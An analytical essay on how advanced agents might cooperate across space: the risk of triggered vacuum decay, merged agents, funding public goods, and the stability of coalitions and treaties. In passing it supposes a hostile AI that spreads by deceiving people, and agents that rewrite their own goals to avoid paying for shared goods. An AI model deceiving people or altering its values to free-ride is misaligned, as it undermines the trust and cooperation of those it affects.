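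Physicists have long argued from natural experiments. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) describes how they have used cosmic rays, which collide at high energies all the time, to show that particle colliders are safe. Strumia (2023) calculates in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* that vacuum decay would take roughly a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, which high-energy collisions almost never produce. Nature's record is therefore good evidence that ordinary collisions are harmless, but very weak evidence about a machine built to bring a thousand of these particles together.

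The forum essay *Destroying the universe* considers how hard it would be to build a device that triggers vacuum decay. The device would need less than a kilojoule of energy, which an electric kettle uses in about half a second. But the particles would have to converge in one exact quantum state, and preparing even one pair this way looks fantastical. Tiny black holes might also do it, though physicists disagree about that. The essay gives a galactic civilisation about a 25% chance of being able to trigger decay, mostly because a theory of quantum gravity might turn out to allow other kinds of decay.

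If vacuum decay requires such precise engineering, it is unlikely to happen by accident, but someone might have a reason to attempt it. Strumia speculates about controlling a bubble to extract energy from it. An agent that thinks it knows how to do this safely might go ahead even if every other agent thinks its calculations are wrong, and the unilateralist's curse is most harmful in such cases.

In 2025 Jordan Stone, who led the survey, argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that settling many stars makes a disaster of this kind nearly certain. Having many settlements protects against local disasters such as asteroid impacts, because the other settlements survive. But each new settlement is also one more place where a disaster that spreads everywhere could start. If each independent settlement has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting one, then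 with 100 billion settlements the total chance is about 10% per century, and one almost certainly starts within 10,000 years. To keep the total risk below 1% for a billion years, the chance per settlement would have to be below one in 10²⁰ per century.

The sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Stone, 2026), says the disaster becomes inevitable because the settlers are powerful, numerous and different from each other, and looks for ways to remove one of these features. It also lists other possible disasters, including self-replicating weapons, faster-than-light travel and ideas that destroy any civilisation that encounters them. Stone thinks self-replicating weapons may be easy to defend against unless someone releases them in empty space and they have time to grow.

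The first weak point in the argument is that these disasters may all be impossible. If the laws of physics rule out triggering vacuum decay, the risk is zero even across 100 billion settlements. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that it can be triggered should therefore put the chance of losing everything this way at no more than 25%, however many settlements there are. Stone puts the chance that at least one such disaster is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

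The argument also depends on the risk staying roughly constant and on the settlements behaving independently. If the settlers become more careful and the risk halves every century, the total risk over all time is only about twice the risk of the first century. If the settlements all run the same program, Stone writes, the probability that one of them starts a disaster is close to either 0 or 1.

Stone thinks one of the best reasons for optimism is that advanced civilisations may come to agree about what is right, so none of them would risk causing vacuum decay. Agents may not need to agree, because almost any goal gives them a reason to avoid it. The paperclip AI and the staple AI have nothing in common morally, but neither can make anything after vacuum decay. The danger therefore comes from agents that misjudge an experiment and from the rare agent that would prefer an empty universe, for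 example to end suffering.

Another objection is that some settlements would survive. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that a large long-term future requires only a minority of settlements to survive, and that some could do so by cutting off all communication. That would help against a hostile AI that spreads by deceiving people, but vacuum decay spreads without communication, so only distance protects against it. In the model in *Destroying the universe*, settlers who expand fast enough keep the galaxies at the outer edge, because a decay bubble that starts behind them never catches up. If they expand a little more slowly, they lose almost everything they have settled.

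Preventing such a disaster could still be the largest gain from cooperation. If there is a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered, and a one-in-ten chance that separate agents would eventually trigger it if they could, their combined expected loss is 2.5% of everything. That is far more than they would waste in a race that goes from a solar system to a whole galaxy in one hop. Agents that use their resources early would lose less, because they would already have more of what they want when the bubble arrived, while agents that plan to wait for a colder universe would lose nearly everything.

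### Why safe borders don't help

Defence dominance protects agents against neighbours who want to take their property, but not against a neighbour's experiment that goes wrong. If an experiment set off vacuum decay, the defenders would have nothing to shoot down at the border. They would also get almost no warning, because the wall of the expanding bubble travels nearly as fast as the light from it.

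Strong defence may even make the problem worse. If B sees A building a dangerous machine, and A's territory is perfectly safe from attack, B can't go in and stop it. In a world where attack works, a coalition of frightened neighbours could at least destroy the machine. Where defence always wins, each agent has complete freedom to run whatever experiments it likes at home, and the only way to restrain it is an agreement that it has already accepted. (If A deliberately used the machine for blackmail, existing holdings would not be safe from attack after all, so the assumption made throughout excludes that case.)

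An agreement could include the majority vote from the table, or a ban on some experiments. People have managed such a ban on a small scale. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until a conference the next February agreed on guidelines. But the pause lasted less than a year, and the microbiologists could mostly see what their colleagues were doing.

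Stone proposes limiting how much any one agent may own, so that nobody has enough energy to start a disaster. This works if triggering vacuum decay takes a giant accelerator. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* imagines one as large as the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the solar system, which would be hard to hide. The limit works less well if several small owners can pool their resources, or if somebody finds a method that takes little energy. Stone also suggests building monitoring into every settlement, with a system that reports dangerous work and deletes its other observations. A joint agent built to enforce the division of the stars could also police experiments.

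All of these have to be in place before the settlers leave, because once an agent is secure in its own territory, nobody can force it to accept an inspector. It might still accept one if the others do the same, since their experiments endanger it as much as its experiments endanger them.

### Several opinions inside one agent

Merging won't solve the problem if it only gives agents the same goal. The agents in the model of the unilateralist's curse already share a goal, and they still make the mistake.

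A merged agent that has settled a galaxy would have billions of colonies, each with its own evidence. If every colony may act on its own estimate, the merged agent suffers from the unilateralist's curse as badly as a crowd of separate agents would. Suppose each colony has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful experiment is safe. Among 100 billion colonies, about 100 would run it.

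The merged agent needs a rule that no colony takes an irreversible step alone. Consulting every colony in the Milky Way takes up to 200,000 years, counting the message and its answer, but a patient agent can wait that long. Separate agents could agree by treaty to build the same rule into their probes, but unlike a merged agent, they would have to keep inspecting each other's launches.

Acting together reduces mistakes only if the members' errors differ. If half of the variance in each agent's error comes from something they all share, such as training data or a wrong theory of physics, averaging five estimates cuts the chance of a mistake in the first example from 31% to 26%, instead of to 13%. If their errors are identical, averaging doesn't help. Bostrom and colleagues similarly point out that voting reduces a group's bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

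A newly merged agent may lose this independence. Five AIs with different designs and histories could have caught each other's errors, but the third AI in Dai's proposal forms one view from everyone's information. If it replaces them with copies of itself, the copies may all make the same error and agree completely.

The merged agent could instead keep the originals, or models of them, as a panel and let each judge dangerous steps separately. Since the members no longer have conflicting interests, they have no reason to lie to one another. But if they share all their experience, as copies of one AI can, their errors will gradually become the same. To keep their judgements independent, the merged agent would have to give up some of the efficiency of having every member learn the same things.

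A merged agent can also make one mistake everywhere. Suppose the irreversible step is a harmful redesign that each owner applies only to its own stars. If five separate agents each have a 31% chance of making the mistake, they ruin 31% of all the stars on average, but the chance that they ruin every star is only 0.3%. A merged agent that averages five independent estimates has a 13% chance of making the mistake, so it ruins fewer stars on average, but it ruins all of them whenever it makes the mistake. If it has only one estimate, the chance of ruining every star is 31%.

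A careful merged agent would try the redesign on a few stars and wait before changing the rest. This would catch any mistake that showed up during the wait, which probably includes most engineering mistakes. It would not catch a mistake in the agent's goals, because the results would look like success to the agent. Five separate agents are unlikely to have the same flaw in their goals, so at least some of the stars would probably avoid the mistake.

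Merging is itself hard to undo, so the agents should consider whether to wait. After a few thousand years they would know more about each other's abilities and about which disasters are possible. But like the oil firms, they would find it harder to agree on shares once they knew who was likely to do well. They could get most of the benefits of both an early agreement and waiting by fixing their shares now and leaving the other permanent choices until later. A temporary ban on dangerous experiments would be worth signing at once, since they could lift it whenever they agreed it was no longer needed.

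## Paying for goods that benefit everyone

A ban on experiments that could destroy whole galaxies protects every agent within reach, including any that refuse to sign it. Economists call this a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed, and one agent's benefit leaves no less for the others. Separate agents tend to contribute too little to public goods, because each weighs its contribution against its own benefit and ignores the benefit to others.

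### Ten agents and one public good

Suppose ten agents can each contribute to a public good. If they spend G units in total, each agent gets a benefit of ln G, the natural logarithm of G, minus its own contribution. One more unit of spending adds about 1/G to each agent's benefit, so each extra unit adds less as G grows.

An agent that cares only about its own result keeps paying as long as 1/G is above 1, so the spending stops at G = 1. If the ten agents split that bill equally, each pays 0.1 and ends with ln 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. (Unequal splits are just as stable, and each agent would like the others to pay.)

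One more unit benefits all ten agents, so together they gain 10/G from it. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson published the general rule that a group should keep paying for a public good until its members' marginal benefits add up to the cost of one more unit. Here that means 10/G = 1, so G = 10. Each agent pays 1 and ends with ln 10 − 1 = 1.30, which is 1.40 more than before. The ten gain 14.0 in total.

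With n agents, separate spending stays at 1 while the best joint spending rises to n. The total gain is n ln n − n + 1:

| Agents | Spending if separate | Spending if joint | Gain for each | Gain for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.62 | 361.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 5,909 |

The gain shrinks if one agent values the good much more than the others do. Keep the ten agents' combined benefit at 10 ln G, but let one of them get 5.5 ln G and the other nine 0.5 ln G each. The large agent now buys 5.5 units by itself. The others pay nothing, because they already have more than they would buy themselves. Raising the total to 10 units would give the ten a combined net gain of only 1.5. If the large agent gets 9.1 ln G and the others 0.1 ln G each, the net gain from paying jointly is just 0.04. An agent that is far larger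 than its neighbours therefore has little reason to merge with them to fund public goods, except perhaps to make them share the cost.

### What NATO's members paid

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this reasoning to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. Deterring the Soviet Union protected every member, regardless of who paid for the soldiers. Advanced agents with safe borders wouldn't need such an alliance against each other, but the same incentives apply to any public good.

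In the model, a large country called Big Atlantis and a small one called Little Atlantis face the same enemy. Big Atlantis buys so much defence that Little Atlantis would have no reason to buy any if its income were unchanged. But Little Atlantis saves money by relying on its ally, and it may spend part of the saving on more defence. The model therefore predicts that small members of an alliance will spend a smaller share of their income on defence than large ones, but may still spend something.

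The 1964 figures roughly fit the expectation that larger allies spend a larger share of their output on defence. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, France 6.7%, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The United States produced 60% of the alliance's combined output and paid 71% of its defence spending. Across all 14 countries, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

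Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% while fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory allows for such spending because the war served Portugal's own purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from cases like this that quarrels within an alliance can enlarge its armies, since members that distrust each other have private reasons to arm.

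The pattern later faded. *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO* (Oneal, 1990) found that the link between size and defence spending had become insignificant. It attributed this to Greece, Turkey and Portugal spending more for their own purposes, and to closer cooperation among the other European members. *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88* (Oneal and Whatley, 1996) pointed out that researchers had rarely checked whether large countries outside alliances also spend a larger share of their income on defence. If they do, some of NATO's pattern may have nothing to do with free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for.

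NATO's figures show who paid, but not how much more the members should have bought. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) estimates the shortfall for climate policy. In its model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions, multiplied by the country's share of world output. Ten countries of equal size would each set a price at 10% of the efficient level, the same shortfall as in the example of the ten agents. With the real sizes of countries, the average price is about 12% of the efficient level, and a more detailed model gives 11%. These are calculations that assume every government looks after only its own country.

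### What agents with safe borders could share

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which space is defence-dominant and settlers govern themselves. It names three public goods they might still need: scientific research, defence against aliens, and resources set aside for impartial moral purposes.

Besides duplicating some research, separate agents would do too little of the kind that everyone can use. The shortfall would be mostly in basic research. An agent that can keep a discovery secret, or sell it, has a reason to do the research. But an agent that discovers a new way someone could accidentally destroy the universe needs its neighbours to know about it, so it has to give the result away, and the neighbours then have little reason to contribute to such research.

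An owner that can hold its stars against anyone needs no common defence against aliens. Agents would need one only if aliens could overcome defences that are good enough against neighbours, perhaps because the aliens had been developing technology for much longer. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that defending Belgium cost NATO almost nothing extra once it was defending Germany and France. Likewise, agents at the edge of a settled region would protect those in the middle, who would not have to contribute. The agents at the edge would build only as much defence as they needed for themselves.

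Resources for moral purposes are the most promising of the three, because an agent can care about what happens around stars it will never own or visit. Forethought points out that a malevolent civilisation could create suffering on an enormous scale within its secure borders. If ten neighbours object equally, each would prefer that another pay that civilisation to stop.

### Small concerns that many agents share

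*Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) describes an imaginary kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants together. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so they would rather keep a coin than give it away. If a tax takes a coin from every noble, however, the peasants receive 1,000 coins, which each noble values 10 times as much as the coin they lost.

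A commenter under *Moral public goods* worked out that the nobles would prefer any tax of up to 90% over no tax. They would most prefer a rate of 45%, which leaves the nobles and the peasants with equal total incomes. If the nobles together earned less than the peasants, they would want no tax.

The economist Milton Friedman described the same situation in 1962, as Forethought notes. Poverty distressed him, but he would benefit equally from its relief no matter who paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to give as long as everyone else did.

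Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to space. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, not because they will use it. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and doesn't value other people's simulations at all.

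If they act separately, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all commit to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth 0.001 units per galaxy, or 1,000 units in total. Nobody has become less selfish, and each person would still prefer to go back to simulations while everyone else kept the deal.

In Forethought's more detailed example, 10 billion people have a total wealth of $100 trillion and can buy three things at $1 a unit. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x is spending on that person's basic needs, y is spending on their own simulations, and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good.

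| | Basic needs | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, deciding jointly | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person deciding alone spends $400 of their $10,000 on basic needs, because beyond that another dollar adds less utility than the 0.025 it would add if spent on simulations. The remaining $9,600 goes on simulations. When everyone decides jointly, a dollar from each person puts $10 billion into the shared good, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility. This is more than a dollar adds when spent on simulations, or on basic needs beyond the first $100, so each person puts $9,900 into the shared good. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

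This works only if enough people take part. Each person in the example values simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so a group of fewer than 5 billion would fund none of it. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

The same condition matters a lot for advanced agents, because there may be only a few of them. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI each own 50 tons of steel, and both also care a little about bridges. If each values a ton of bridge as much as 0.6 tons of its favourite item, turning all the steel into bridges is worth 60 to each of them, compared with the 50 each would get by making its own item. If each values it at 0.4, the bridges are worth only 40 to each, so they do better apart. Two equal agents gain only if each cares more than half as much about the shared good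 as about its own, while ten equal agents need only care more than a tenth as much.

Agents with no aim in common can also compromise by finding a use of resources that suits several aims at once, as Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists did. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which would please people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. Two equal parties can at most double what they get this way. A hundredfold gain would need one kind of society that was nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred parties. A moral public good is easier to extend to many parties because everyone makes more of the same thing.

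### When there is nothing to gain

The gain disappears if the agents have no shared good to fund, as when neither the paperclip AI nor the staple AI cares about bridges or anything else the other values. Agents can also want opposite things. If one values each extra acre of wilderness at 1 and the other at −1, the summed benefit of an acre is zero, so under Samuelson's rule they should not pay for any.

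The gain from merging also vanishes if the agents already spend everything on the same aim. A hundred agents that want only flourishing civilisations will spend all their resources on them without an agreement. Similarly, if two countries already tax their citizens to spend all they can on the same shared good, merging the countries would add nothing to it. The gain is therefore largest for agents whose main aims differ but who agree about something they care about less.

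The gain from merging may be small even for these agents if their own wants are limited. If each of them wants one star for itself and has no use for a second, it will spend the rest of its resources on the shared good even without merging. Forethought expects most spending to go toward wants that can never be fully satisfied, because very rich agents quickly satisfy their limited ones. The paperclip AI is an extreme example of an agent with an unlimited want.

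People today often do neither. They seem to give away a fixed share of their income, and they rarely give much more after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. Agents like that would not respond to a joint commitment, even though it makes the shared good much cheaper for each of them. Another commenter on Christiano's post suspected that people give to the poor mainly to be seen as good, citing how little countries do together to fight poverty. Someone who gives for that reason gains nothing when others give. Whether AI systems would share these habits is hard to guess and presumably depends on how their makers train them.

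Agents might also prefer a narrower good to the most widely shared one. Suppose 1 billion people out of 10 billion belong to one nation, and each of them values a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 and a dollar spent on everyone at 0.0001. If all 1 billion give a dollar to the nation, each member gets 10 million in value. If all 10 billion give a dollar to the good that everyone shares, each member gets only 1 million. The members gain more by funding the national good, so the gains from shared aims could lead to several unions instead of one.

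A union might fund things that outsiders dislike. For example, Forethought mentions that people might agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. It also warns that a group with a common aim may be easier to threaten, because a blackmailer can threaten all its members with one thing they all hate. Safe borders don't prevent this, since the blackmailer can carry out the threat in its own star systems. Forethought doesn't expect the group to be worse off overall because of threats, but thinks they might harm agents that care mostly about preventing bad things.

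### Making everyone pay

Ten agents could reach the best spending on a public good without merging if they signed a contract under which each pays a tenth of every unit that any of them buys. An extra unit would then cost each agent 0.1, so each would want more as long as its benefit from that unit, 1/G, is above 0.1, and all ten would agree on G = 10. Olson and Zeckhauser made the same point about alliances, which buy the right amount when members share the cost of each extra unit in proportion to what they gain from it.

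If the agents value the good differently, each has a reason to understate how much the good is worth to it, as the buyer of an engine does. Inspecting each other's goals would again solve this problem.

Distance is a more serious problem for moral public goods. In the nightwatchman essay's example, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some of his computers with blissful minds, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From space, a computer running Earl looks much the same as a computer running bliss. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the bargain for more than 2 million years before the news reached him. Forethought suggests that coercive taxation may be the best way to fund such goods. The limited agent that polices the division of the stars might also collect the taxes, and it wouldn't matter much if a few people avoided paying.

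Voluntary contracts have trouble when many people are involved. An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough others sign. Forethought considers 1,000 people who each value a dollar of the shared good at 1 cent, and a contract that takes $1 from every signer if at least 900 sign. If it succeeded, each signer would get $9 of benefit for $1, but anyone who hadn't signed would get the $9 free. A person gains from signing only if their signature might be the 900th. In the stable outcome where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds a third of the time.

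If 100 million people each valued a dollar spent on the good at a thousandth of a cent, a successful contract would give each signer $900 of benefit for $1, but the contract would nearly always fail. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, though the same equation gives about 0.1%.

A few advanced agents can do better with a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Each of the ten then knows that its refusal would return everyone to −0.1, so it signs. Among people such a contract is fragile, because somebody always refuses for reasons that nobody foresaw. Forethought thinks it might work for perfectly rational agents that can see each other's goals, but it sees a deeper problem. An agent that expects such an offer can rewrite itself beforehand so that it no longer cares about the shared good. The others will then leave it out of the contract, and by its original standards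 it benefits without contributing. If every agent does this, nobody is left to contribute. The others could announce in advance that they will require a signature from any agent that ever cared about the good, but then the outcome depends on who commits first.

Agents that reason alike might not need a contract. Under a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, including agents it can never meet. If it pays for the shared good, the others probably will too, so it can't expect to keep its money while they give theirs. Forethought argues that this reasoning could persuade even an agent that ruled the whole Earth to contribute, because of its counterparts elsewhere. The argument depends on a disputed view of rational choice and on how closely the agents' decisions match. Forethought's researchers disagree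 about how often agents that reason alike also want the same things for themselves, which affects how much such an agent could expect to gain.

Today's AI systems seem to need enforcement much as people do. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained AI agents on rewards for a group's results. In its public goods game, the smaller model's contributions peaked at training step 100, collapsed at step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. In a separate game between teams, the agents mostly stopped fighting but still contributed almost nothing to a public good. They cut their spending against the other team from 56% of their tokens to about 2%, but kept most of the savings or gave them to their own team. A pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%. These are small games played by current models,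 so they are weak evidence about agents that can inspect each other's goals.

Merging would solve some of these problems. A merged agent that gives its makers equal weight automatically adds up their benefits, because it maximises the sum. It doesn't need to check who paid, and it can change the amount as it learns more. Merging doesn't stop agents from gaining an advantage by rewriting their goals beforehand, since an agent that has stopped caring about the shared good will demand its full share of private goods before it agrees to merge. Nor does merging give an agent a reason to join if the others would merge and pay for the good without it.

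## Why some agents would stay outside

Ten agents that merged to pay for a public good would each gain 1.40, but they might not merge, because each might do even better if the other nine merged without it. Governments deal with this by taxing everyone, including people who would rather not pay. Where defence is so strong that attack is pointless, nobody can tax an unwilling agent, so a union contains only the agents that choose to join.

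### Nine who pay and one who doesn't

In the earlier example, each agent gets ln G minus its own payment. In a full union, the agents spend 10 units and each gets 1.30. If one agent refuses and the other nine go ahead, they spend 9 units and each gets 1.20. The refuser pays nothing and gets ln 9 = 2.20, which is 0.89 more than it would get as a member.

If each agent expects the others to merge whether or not it joins, no union of any size can form. An agent that joins adds about one unit to the total. That unit is worth 0.69 to the agent when a union grows from one member to two, and less at every larger size, but the agent gives up at least 0.9 to join.

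If one refusal ends the plan, as under the contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, an agent that refuses gets −0.1 and would rather join. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the agent's forecast of what the other nine will do differs.

An agent can choose to stay out only before the merger, because afterwards it has no resources of its own to leave with. Under a treaty, members could also break the agreement later. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett treats staying out of a treaty and breaking it as separate problems, and finds that staying out is the one that limits cooperation. Cheating can harm the other members no more than leaving would, so a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also deter them from cheating. A merger removes the risk of cheating, but it is no better than a treaty at getting agents to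 join.

### Joining only if everyone joins

Each of the ten agents could announce that it will merge only if all the others do. But once one agent has refused, the other nine get 1.20 each by merging anyway and −0.1 each by keeping their word, so an agent that can work this out will not believe the announcements.

The nine could deter refusal by threatening to cut their spending to just under 3.7 units instead of abandoning the union. A refuser gets ln G for free, which is less than a member's 1.30 if G is below about 3.7. This threat is easier to believe because each of the nine would lose 0.30 by carrying it out, compared with 1.30 by abandoning the union, though they would still rather not do it.

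Merging makes it harder for members to keep a threat they would rather not carry out, unless they plan for it. A merged agent that simply maximises the nine members' combined benefit will spend 9 units, whatever its makers announced. To make the threat credible, the members would have to build it into the merged agent and let the tenth agent check that it is there. In Dai's proposal, the parties already verify the new agent while they construct it, so they could presumably let the tenth agent observe too. Governments can't bind their successors this firmly, so advanced agents might form larger unions than countries do.

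But the tenth agent can bind itself too. If it first rewrites itself so that it can never join, the threat only hurts the nine. Each agent therefore has a reason to be the first to commit to staying out. If several commit at once, they all stay out, and if all ten do, no union forms.

Suppose that nobody can bind itself, but everyone foresees how the others will react:

- If a member leaves a union of three, the other two would get −0.31 each by carrying on and −0.1 by splitting up, so they split up. The leaver also gets −0.1, which is less than its 0.10 as a member, so a union of three holds together.
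- An agent that leaves a union of four knows that the other three will carry on. It gets ln 3 = 1.10 instead of 0.39, so it leaves.
- Unions of five to eight also shrink to three, because their members get at most 1.08 each, less than the 1.10 they would get as outsiders once the union had shrunk to three.
- Members of a union of nine get 1.20 each, which is more than 1.10, so that union holds.
- A union of ten loses one member, because the leaver knows that the other nine will stay together.

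So nine agents merge and one stays outside. Together the ten agents lose only 0.05 out of a possible 13.0, but the outsider gets almost twice as much as each member. The result depends on the narrow gap between 1.08 and 1.10. If a union of eight were slightly better for its members, it would also be stable, and two agents would stay out.

The working paper *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* also assumes that countries predict the consequences of joining or leaving a treaty, and finds that the resulting treaties survive renegotiation.

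### Mergers that hurt their own members

In a race for unowned resources, agents can end up worse off by merging if only some of them do. Suppose ten equal agents race for a prize worth 100 under Dai's rule, which gives each a share proportional to its effort. Each agent's net gain is the prize divided by the square of the number of contestants, or 1. Agents that merge count as a single contestant, so they have to split one contestant's gain.

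| Agents that merge | Contestants left | Each member nets | Each outsider nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | – |

Before the merger, seven of the ten agents together spend 63, win 70% of the prize of 100 and net 7. After merging, they no longer compete with one another, so they cut their total spending to about 19. The three outsiders respond by raising theirs from 9 to about 19 each. The merged agent now wins only a quarter of the prize and nets 6.25. A merger of eight would leave its members better off, but each outsider would net eight times as much as each member.

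Even the full union is unstable here. Each member gets 10, but an agent that leaves gets 25 if the other nine stay together. If a second agent leaves too, so that only eight stay, the first still gets 11.1.

Economists know this pattern from ordinary industries as the "merger paradox". It comes from *Losses from Merger*, a 1980 working paper that Salant, Switzer and Reynolds published in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*. They assumed identical firms that make the same product at a constant cost per unit, face a straight-line demand curve, and each choose how much to make while taking the others' output as given. A merged firm cuts production to raise the price, and its competitors then produce more. The merged firm earns less than its parts did unless at least 80% of the firms merge.

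By their formula, a merger among ten firms is profitable only if at least nine join, compared with eight of ten in the race. In both cases, the required share approaches 100% as the number of competitors grows. With 100 equal racers, at least 91 have to merge to gain from it.

A merged firm could produce exactly what its parts produced before, but it would then want to cut back, and its competitors know that. Salant and colleagues note that the loss disappears if the merged firm can choose its output first and let the others respond. Advanced agents may be able to do this by showing rivals a launch programme that can no longer be changed. In the race, the seven merged agents would then do best by spending about 42, which would discourage the outsiders and raise the merged agents' net gain from 6.25 to 8.3. Each outsider would net 2.8, still more than twice as much as each member.

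The merged agent might also enter several contestants in the same contest. *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) finds that whether a merger benefits its members depends on the form of the contest afterwards, how strongly it rewards extra effort, and the number of contestants. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) studies how many of its entries a merged contestant should keep.

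When shares are proportional to effort, extra entries make no difference, because two half-size fleets together win the same share as one full-size fleet. Extra entries matter when doubling a fleet less than doubles what it wins. Take the earlier formula with r = 0.5, where a contestant has to put in four times its rival's effort to win twice as much. Each of the ten agents then nets 5.5 alone. If a merged agent can enter only one contestant, even a merger of nine loses, netting 37.5 where its members together netted 49.5 before. If it keeps all its entries, a merger of just four gains slightly, with each member netting 5.6, up from 5.5, but each outsider nets 6.2.

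The paradox depends heavily on the rules of the race. It also requires agents that could spend more than they do. If the prize is worth 1,000 and each agent has only 1 unit to spend, all of them spend everything, and a merger of seven changes nothing because the merged agent also spends everything it has. A merged agent might also save resources, for example by doing its research only once, and these savings could outweigh a small loss from the race.

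### How large a union can hold together

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Agents with safe borders would also have no outside authority to enforce their agreements. He modeled countries that decide once whether to sign and countries that interact indefinitely. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

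The 1998 paper gives a simple version. Suppose each of five countries can pay 4 for something that gives all five countries 3 each. A country that pays alone loses 1, so none does. If two countries sign a treaty to pay, they get 6 − 4 = 2 each, and the three outsiders get 6 each. A third country would get only 9 − 4 = 5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty ends up with two members, although each country would get 11 if all five signed.

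If paying costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of d, the stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members greater than c/d. If c = 149 and d = 1, all 150 countries will sign, but each gains only 1. If c = 4 and d = 3, only two will sign, although full cooperation would give each country 446. Barrett concludes that treaties among many countries hold best when there is little to gain.

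Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In the fishery model, two countries could restrain each other by threatening to return to rivalry for good after any cheating. Barrett objects that nobody should believe this threat, because after someone cheated, everyone would gain by making up and starting again. He proposes a milder punishment, in which the cheat pays its share for one period while the others don't. With the numbers above, each of the others gets 3 during that period. If they forgave the cheat at once, each would get 2 in a treaty between two countries and 5 in a treaty among three. The milder punishment therefore fails with as few as three countries, because the others would rather forgive than punish.

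Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, think this pessimism depends too much on particular cost curves. If each extra unit of the public good is worth the same to every country, and the cost of each further unit rises at a steady or increasing rate, a stable treaty never has more than three members. Without that restriction on costs, it can have any number of members. They argue that the restriction typically fails when countries can choose among several technologies. If joining becomes cheaper as more countries join, enough early members can lead all the others to join. But they cite laboratory experiments that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game.

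Cheaper technology can also reduce cooperation and its benefits. In one of their examples, each of ten countries can produce one unit of a public good, which is worth 1 to every country. If a unit costs 4.5 to produce, a stable treaty has five members, and the ten countries gain 27.5 in total. If the cost falls to 1.5, the treaty shrinks to two members and the total gain falls to 17. Agents that improve their technology before they negotiate might therefore end up with a smaller union.

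All these results assume that an agent deciding whether to join takes the others' decisions as fixed. The economists Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra drop that assumption in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001). In their model, identical agents propose unions one after another, everyone has full information, and agreements are binding. A union can't change its membership once it forms, and each agent correctly predicts which unions will form after it makes its choice.

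In their main example, producing z units costs an agent z²/2, and every agent benefits from every unit. Each member of a union of s agents therefore produces s units. With four agents, a full union gives each of them 8. If one agent commits to staying alone, the other three still do best by uniting. The agent outside then gets 9.5 and the other three get 5.5 each, so one agent stays alone. With five agents, everyone unites, because if one left, the other four would split into one and three. The agent that left would get 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets in the full union.

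Full unions form only for certain numbers of agents, starting with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. Ten agents split into a union of eight and a union of two. The table compares this prediction with what happens if each agent takes the others' decisions as fixed, in which case only three agents unite:

| Ten agents | Members of the large union get | Outsiders get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | – | 9.5 each | 95 |
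| Others' decisions fixed: three unite | 11.5 each | 15.5 each | 143 |
| Ray and Vohra: eight unite, two pair up | 36 each | 66 each | 420 |
| All unite | 50 each | – | 500 |

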